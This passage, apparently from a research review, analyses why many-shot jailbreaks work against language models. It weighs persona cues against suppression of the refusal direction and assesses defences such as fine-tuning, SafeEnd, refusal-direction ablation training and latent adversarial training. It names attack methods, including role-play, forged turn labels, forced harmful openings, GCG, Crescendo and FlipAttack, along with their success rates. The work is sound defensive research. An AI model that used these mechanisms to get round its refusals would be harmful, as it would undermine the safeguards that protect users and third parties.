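A test on 15 new system prompts, which assigned everyday roles such as English tutor or data analyst, is more informative. Park and colleagues projected the activations from these prompts onto the axis they had fitted with the personality prompts. The correlation between the projections and attack success fell to 0.61, which still shows that the axis captures something beyond the original five personas. But Park and colleagues make no causal claim about the axis, and no one has checked how closely it aligns with a causally tested refusal direction.

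The study therefore makes it plausible that a persona can act through a refusal signal, but does not establish it. The DAN role-play results in *HARC* are better evidence on this point.

The relationship between persona and refusal also varies between models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* measured the direction in which a role-play prompt shifts the activations for a harmful request. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba, −0.49 in RWKV-6 and +0.65 in Llama-3.1 8B. A shift along the persona direction would therefore lower the refusal projection at the measured layer in the first two models, which could look like refusal suppression, but raise it in Llama.

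In Falcon-Mamba, the role-play attack succeeded 30.0% of the time when only the refusal direction was strengthened, and 17.5% of the time when the persona direction was also removed. The persona therefore seems to contribute to the attack in a way that strengthening the refusal direction doesn't fully counteract.

Zhong and Li's work also suggests that something other than the refusal direction can reduce refusals, with evidence from a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. Adding their compliance vector cut refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%. Removing it two layers later raised refusals to 75.7%, while removing a random direction left them at 32.3%. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction was −0.28.

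A drop in the refusal projection under harmful demonstrations would therefore not rule out the persona account. Researchers could test whether a persona causes the drop by removing the persona vector, keeping the demonstrations in the prompt, and checking whether the projection and refusal both recover.

Researchers could also restore the model's projection onto the refusal direction and then ask unrelated questions. If the model refuses harmful requests again but still gives malicious answers to harmless ones, the demonstrations must have changed more than refusal.

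## Defences as tests of the mechanism

A defence that stops a many-shot jailbreak must change something the attack depends on, so each defence is also a test of the mechanism. But a defence can work without undoing the original cause, and it is informative about the mechanism only if it changes one identifiable thing. A filter that deleted every long prompt, for example, would stop the attack completely but reveal nothing about how demonstrations work.

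### Fine-tuning against the attack

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that end with the assistant refusing a harmful request or answering politely after a series of insults. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

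They also tested a defence that needs no training. Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking, and a company that hosts a model can strip these from whatever a user submits. The attacker then has to mark the invented turns with made-up labels. With the longest prompts (28 demonstrations for the third harmful set and 48 for the others), Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these shares of answers inappropriate:

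| Demonstrations | Original model | Original model, made-up labels | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% |

The fine-tuning used examples from set 1 and the insults, so its success on sets 2 and 3 shows that the protection carries over to new material.

The fine-tuning also changed the shape of the many-shot curve. Anil and colleagues had found that training against the attack raised the curve without changing its slope. After Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers stayed roughly level or rose slightly on three of the four sets as the number of demonstrations grew. They attribute this to the made-up labels in half of their training attacks. Their training prompts also contained up to 65 demonstrations, compared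 with ten in the earlier work, and this difference could matter as much.

On set 1 the curve still sloped downwards. They estimate that harmful answers would return at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so someone could test the estimate directly.

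In the test of in-context learning, both models had to infer from examples, without instructions, that they should label each digit in a string as even or odd. Accuracy was almost identical before and after fine-tuning, with one to 64 examples. A model can therefore lose most of its response to harmful demonstrations and still learn this task from examples.

That doesn't show that the two were separate to begin with. The original attack may have used the same learning process as any other task, and fine-tuning may have added a check that detects a run of misbehaving assistant turns and makes the model ignore it. The digit task is also easy to preserve, since it resembles the puzzles in the training data and doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned. A harder test would use harmless examples that do conflict with the model's training, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative".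 If fine-tuning also weakened learning from those examples, it would have made the model less likely in general to let examples override its training.

The insults are more informative about refusal, because the right response in that case is a polite answer. Fine-tuning therefore can't have stopped the insults by protecting the refusal direction. But the model may have learned to resist each kind of attack separately, since its training included both. Training on harmful requests alone and then testing on insults would settle this. If the protection carried over, the training would have changed something broader than refusal, such as the tendency to continue an assistant's earlier behaviour.

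The made-up labels control for length and content. The demonstrations contain the same harmful text at nearly the same length, yet on set 1 the share of inappropriate answers fell from 44% to 1%. In this model, a long harmful text is evidently not enough. The examples also have to look like the assistant's own turns. That fits the persona account well, but genuine turns might also lower the refusal projection more than quoted ones do. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a small model can't make sense of unfamiliar labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because insult demonstrations with made-up labels still worked 73% of the time according to Claude and 54% according to GPT-4. Perhaps the labels weaken the influence of every demonstration, leaving enough to change the model's tone but not to overcome its refusal.

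They also tried steering the model with vectors that distinguish the user's text from the assistant's. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal in-context learning. They didn't try steering along the refusal direction, so this failure is not evidence for or against the refusal-suppression account.

### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues derived their defence, SafeEnd, from their theory that harmful demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning. If that is right, a demonstration of refusal should act like a training step in the opposite direction. SafeEnd adds one fixed exchange to every prompt, consisting of a question about getting around security checks and a short refusal. On Llama-3.1 8B with requests from HarmBench, a public test set, its effect depended almost entirely on where the exchange went:

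| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | |
| Before the demonstrations | 58.0% | −0.2 |
| Among the demonstrations | 42.5% | −0.9 |
| After the target request | 4.2% | −3.7 |

It isn't clear how many demonstrations produced the undefended rate of 63.5%. In the main results it is the rate for 32 demonstrations, but in the test of longer prompts it is the peak, reached at 64. The defence clearly works either way, because the defended rate is so much lower, but the mismatch makes it hard to say how the benefit changes with the number of demonstrations.

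The explanation is less convincing than the result. Chen and colleagues write the total shift in the activation at the target request x as a sum:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The first term is the drift caused by the harmful demonstrations, and the second is the correction from the refusal. In a causal transformer, later tokens can't change the activations at earlier ones, so ΔZ_safe(x) is exactly zero when the refusal comes after the request. A refusal placed before the request can change the request's activations, but it had far less effect there. A simple sum also doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it can't explain why the refusal had about 16 times as much effect on the log-odds after the request as before the demonstrations.

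SafeEnd could still restore the refusal projection at the tokens just before the answer, which come after both the request and the refusal, but Chen and colleagues report no activations with the defence in place. More simply, the model may just continue refusing because the last thing it reads is an assistant refusing. Kwon's work on forced openings suggests that a few affirmative words can make a model continue with a harmful answer, and SafeEnd may work through the same effect in reverse.

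Another possibility is that the added exchange makes the model treat the target request as already dealt with. Results on harmless requests count against this, because the model evidently still goes back to the earlier request and usually answers it. With the exchange added, Llama-3.1 8B solved 77.8% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test set, compared with 78.1% without it. Its refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

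The defence adds the same refusal to every request, so if it is equally selective during an attack, the model must still have some information about the request's harmfulness after the demonstrations. But the tests on harmless requests included no harmful demonstrations. Testing selectivity during an attack would require a harmless request after a full set of harmful demonstrations, with the refusal added at the end. Replacing the refusal with a harmless question and answer would also show whether any interruption at that point weakens the attack.

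SafeEnd stopped other attacks even more completely. On GPT-4o, it cut the success of Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, from 100% to 0% on AdvBench. It therefore doesn't seem to counteract anything specific to many-shot prompts. A recent refusal may be a strong cue to refuse again, whatever came before it. SafeEnd is a promising defence, but its success is weak evidence about why many-shot prompts work.

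### Training a model to refuse without the direction

A much better test would use a model that can refuse without its usual refusal direction. If demonstrations work mainly by suppressing that direction, such a model should resist them.

No one has run the restoration test on many-shot prompts, but Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on four other attacks before introducing this kind of training in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They collected successful prompts from optimised suffixes (GCG), automatic rewriting (PAIR), a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) and hand-written templates. They then fixed the projection of the model's activations onto the refusal direction at its average for plain harmful requests. This almost completely disabled all four attacks in three models.

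Yu and colleagues' training method sets a model's projection onto the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests while the model reads a harmful one, and trains the model to refuse anyway. They conclude that jailbreaks share a general mechanism, the loss of the refusal direction. Their experiment is good evidence that a low projection was necessary for the attacks they tested, but they did not include many-shot prompts.

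*Beyond Surface Alignment* develops this idea into a method called DeepRefusal, which ablates the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training, usually with a probability of 0.5. The training data also include answers that begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens and then turn into refusals. Results on Llama-3 8B show what each part contributes:

| Training | Attack success with the direction ablated | Attack success with a forced harmful opening |
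|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With ablation | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training with the refusal direction ablated made the model almost immune to ablation but gave it no protection against forced openings. Training with harmful openings had nearly the opposite effect. So at least in this model, a forced opening can't work only by suppressing the refusal direction, because the model that could refuse without that direction still complied when its opening was forced.

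The same comparison would be very informative for many-shot prompts, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* doesn't include them. Its attacks are hand-written templates, requests disguised as code, GCG, forced openings and two versions of ablation.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* goes further by training several refusal directions in turn. In each of ten rounds, the method finds a direction that controls refusal, ablates it together with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. In Llama-3 8B, ablating all ten directions after training raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When each round ablated only the latest direction, attack success in the same test was 97%. Ablating the earlier directions during training therefore seems essential, since otherwise the model can keep relying on them.

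These models were not tested on many-shot prompts either. Six other attacks had an average success rate of 1.6% across five models. Forced openings succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, but 83.5% to 87.5% of the time against Llama-3 8B. Being able to refuse without the usual direction therefore protects some models against forced openings but not others, so testing many-shot prompts on only one model would not be enough.

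Some evidence suggests that this kind of training helps against an attack known to depend on suppression. FlipAttack reverses the word order of a harmful request and asks the model to decode it. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the attack succeeded 82% of the time and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. Fail-closed training of the same base model reduced FlipAttack's success rate to 21.5%. An attack that depends on suppression may therefore still sometimes succeed against a model trained this way.

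### A defence that someone did test on demonstrations

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests its method on many-shot prompts, but only in combination with GCG. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the residual stream that make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite them. The changes can point in any direction, so the method isn't specific to the refusal direction.

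The combined attack succeeded on 16.5% of requests to the original Llama-3 8B. Ordinary refusal training cut this to 3.3%, and adding latent training, along with similar training on the input embeddings, cut it to zero. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary refusal training, and latent training added at most 3.3 points. Since the prompts also contained GCG suffixes, the results don't measure how well the demonstrations would have worked alone.

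Latent training also leaves the model dependent on its refusal direction. When other researchers ablated the direction in Llama-3 8B models trained this way, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* and 91.0% of the time in *Beyond Surface Alignment*.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar dependence in Llama-2 7B after an earlier form of the training. In the trained model, two components explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations for harmful and harmless instructions, up from about 54% in the original model. When each model's own refusal direction was ablated, the trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. Abbas and colleagues describe the trained model as more vulnerable, but with 520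 requests, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

A defence against many-shot attacks can stop the demonstrations from lowering the projection onto the refusal direction, or it can let the model refuse even when the projection is low. A model with only the first kind of defence could resist a many-shot attack but not ablation, even if both work by removing the refusal direction. Latent training may be a defence of the first kind, in which case its success is compatible with the refusal-suppression account but doesn't test it. Ablation during training aims at the second kind, so it is a better test.

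### What a many-shot test would show

The toy model from the discussion of ablation makes the logic concrete. There, the log-odds of compliance are 2 − 2p + s, where p is the refusal projection and s is any other effect of the demonstrations. Suppose that training adds a backup refusal signal of 3, which the demonstrations don't affect, and that the model uses whichever signal is larger:

| Effect of the demonstrations | Compliance in the original model | Compliance with the backup signal |
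|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| p falls from 3 to 1 | 50% | 2% |
| p stays at 3 and s rises to 4 | 50% | 50% |

The backup protects the model completely if demonstrations work by lowering the projection, but makes no difference if they work by cueing a task or persona strong enough to outweigh refusal. Testing the backup would therefore give evidence for or against the refusal-suppression account.

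A model trained with ablation has to be compared with one that had the same training without it. DeepRefusal and fail-closed training both use thousands of examples of refusal, and Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that such examples alone can prevent most attacks that would otherwise succeed. Only the extra protection from ablation would be evidence about the refusal direction. The four versions of Llama-3 8B in *Beyond Surface Alignment* already provide this comparison. If the version trained only with ablation resisted demonstrations and the version trained only with harmful openings did not, suppression would be the better explanation. The opposite result would suggest that demonstrations work more like forced openings, by giving the model a pattern to continue.

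Those models accept only about 8,000 tokens, enough for roughly 50 demonstrations of the length that Ackerman and Panickssery used. Repeating the training on Llama-3.1 8B would allow much longer prompts. Researchers would also need to compare whole curves, because a delayed attack could look like immunity if they tested only one number of demonstrations.

A failure of the defence would also need a further check, because the demonstrations might suppress the backup directions along with the original one. If the model complied while the projections onto all the trained directions stayed high, that would be strong evidence that the demonstrations act in some other way.

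The training might also be too narrow. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of latent adversarial training, whose simulated attacks cover a smaller range of harmful behaviour than real jailbreaks do. Similarly, a model trained to refuse short requests without its refusal direction may fail to refuse after 50 invented exchanges simply because it was never trained on long prompts. Ablating the direction and making harmful requests after 50 harmless exchanges would test for this. If the model refused those requests but complied after 50 harmful exchanges, prompt length could not explain the failure.
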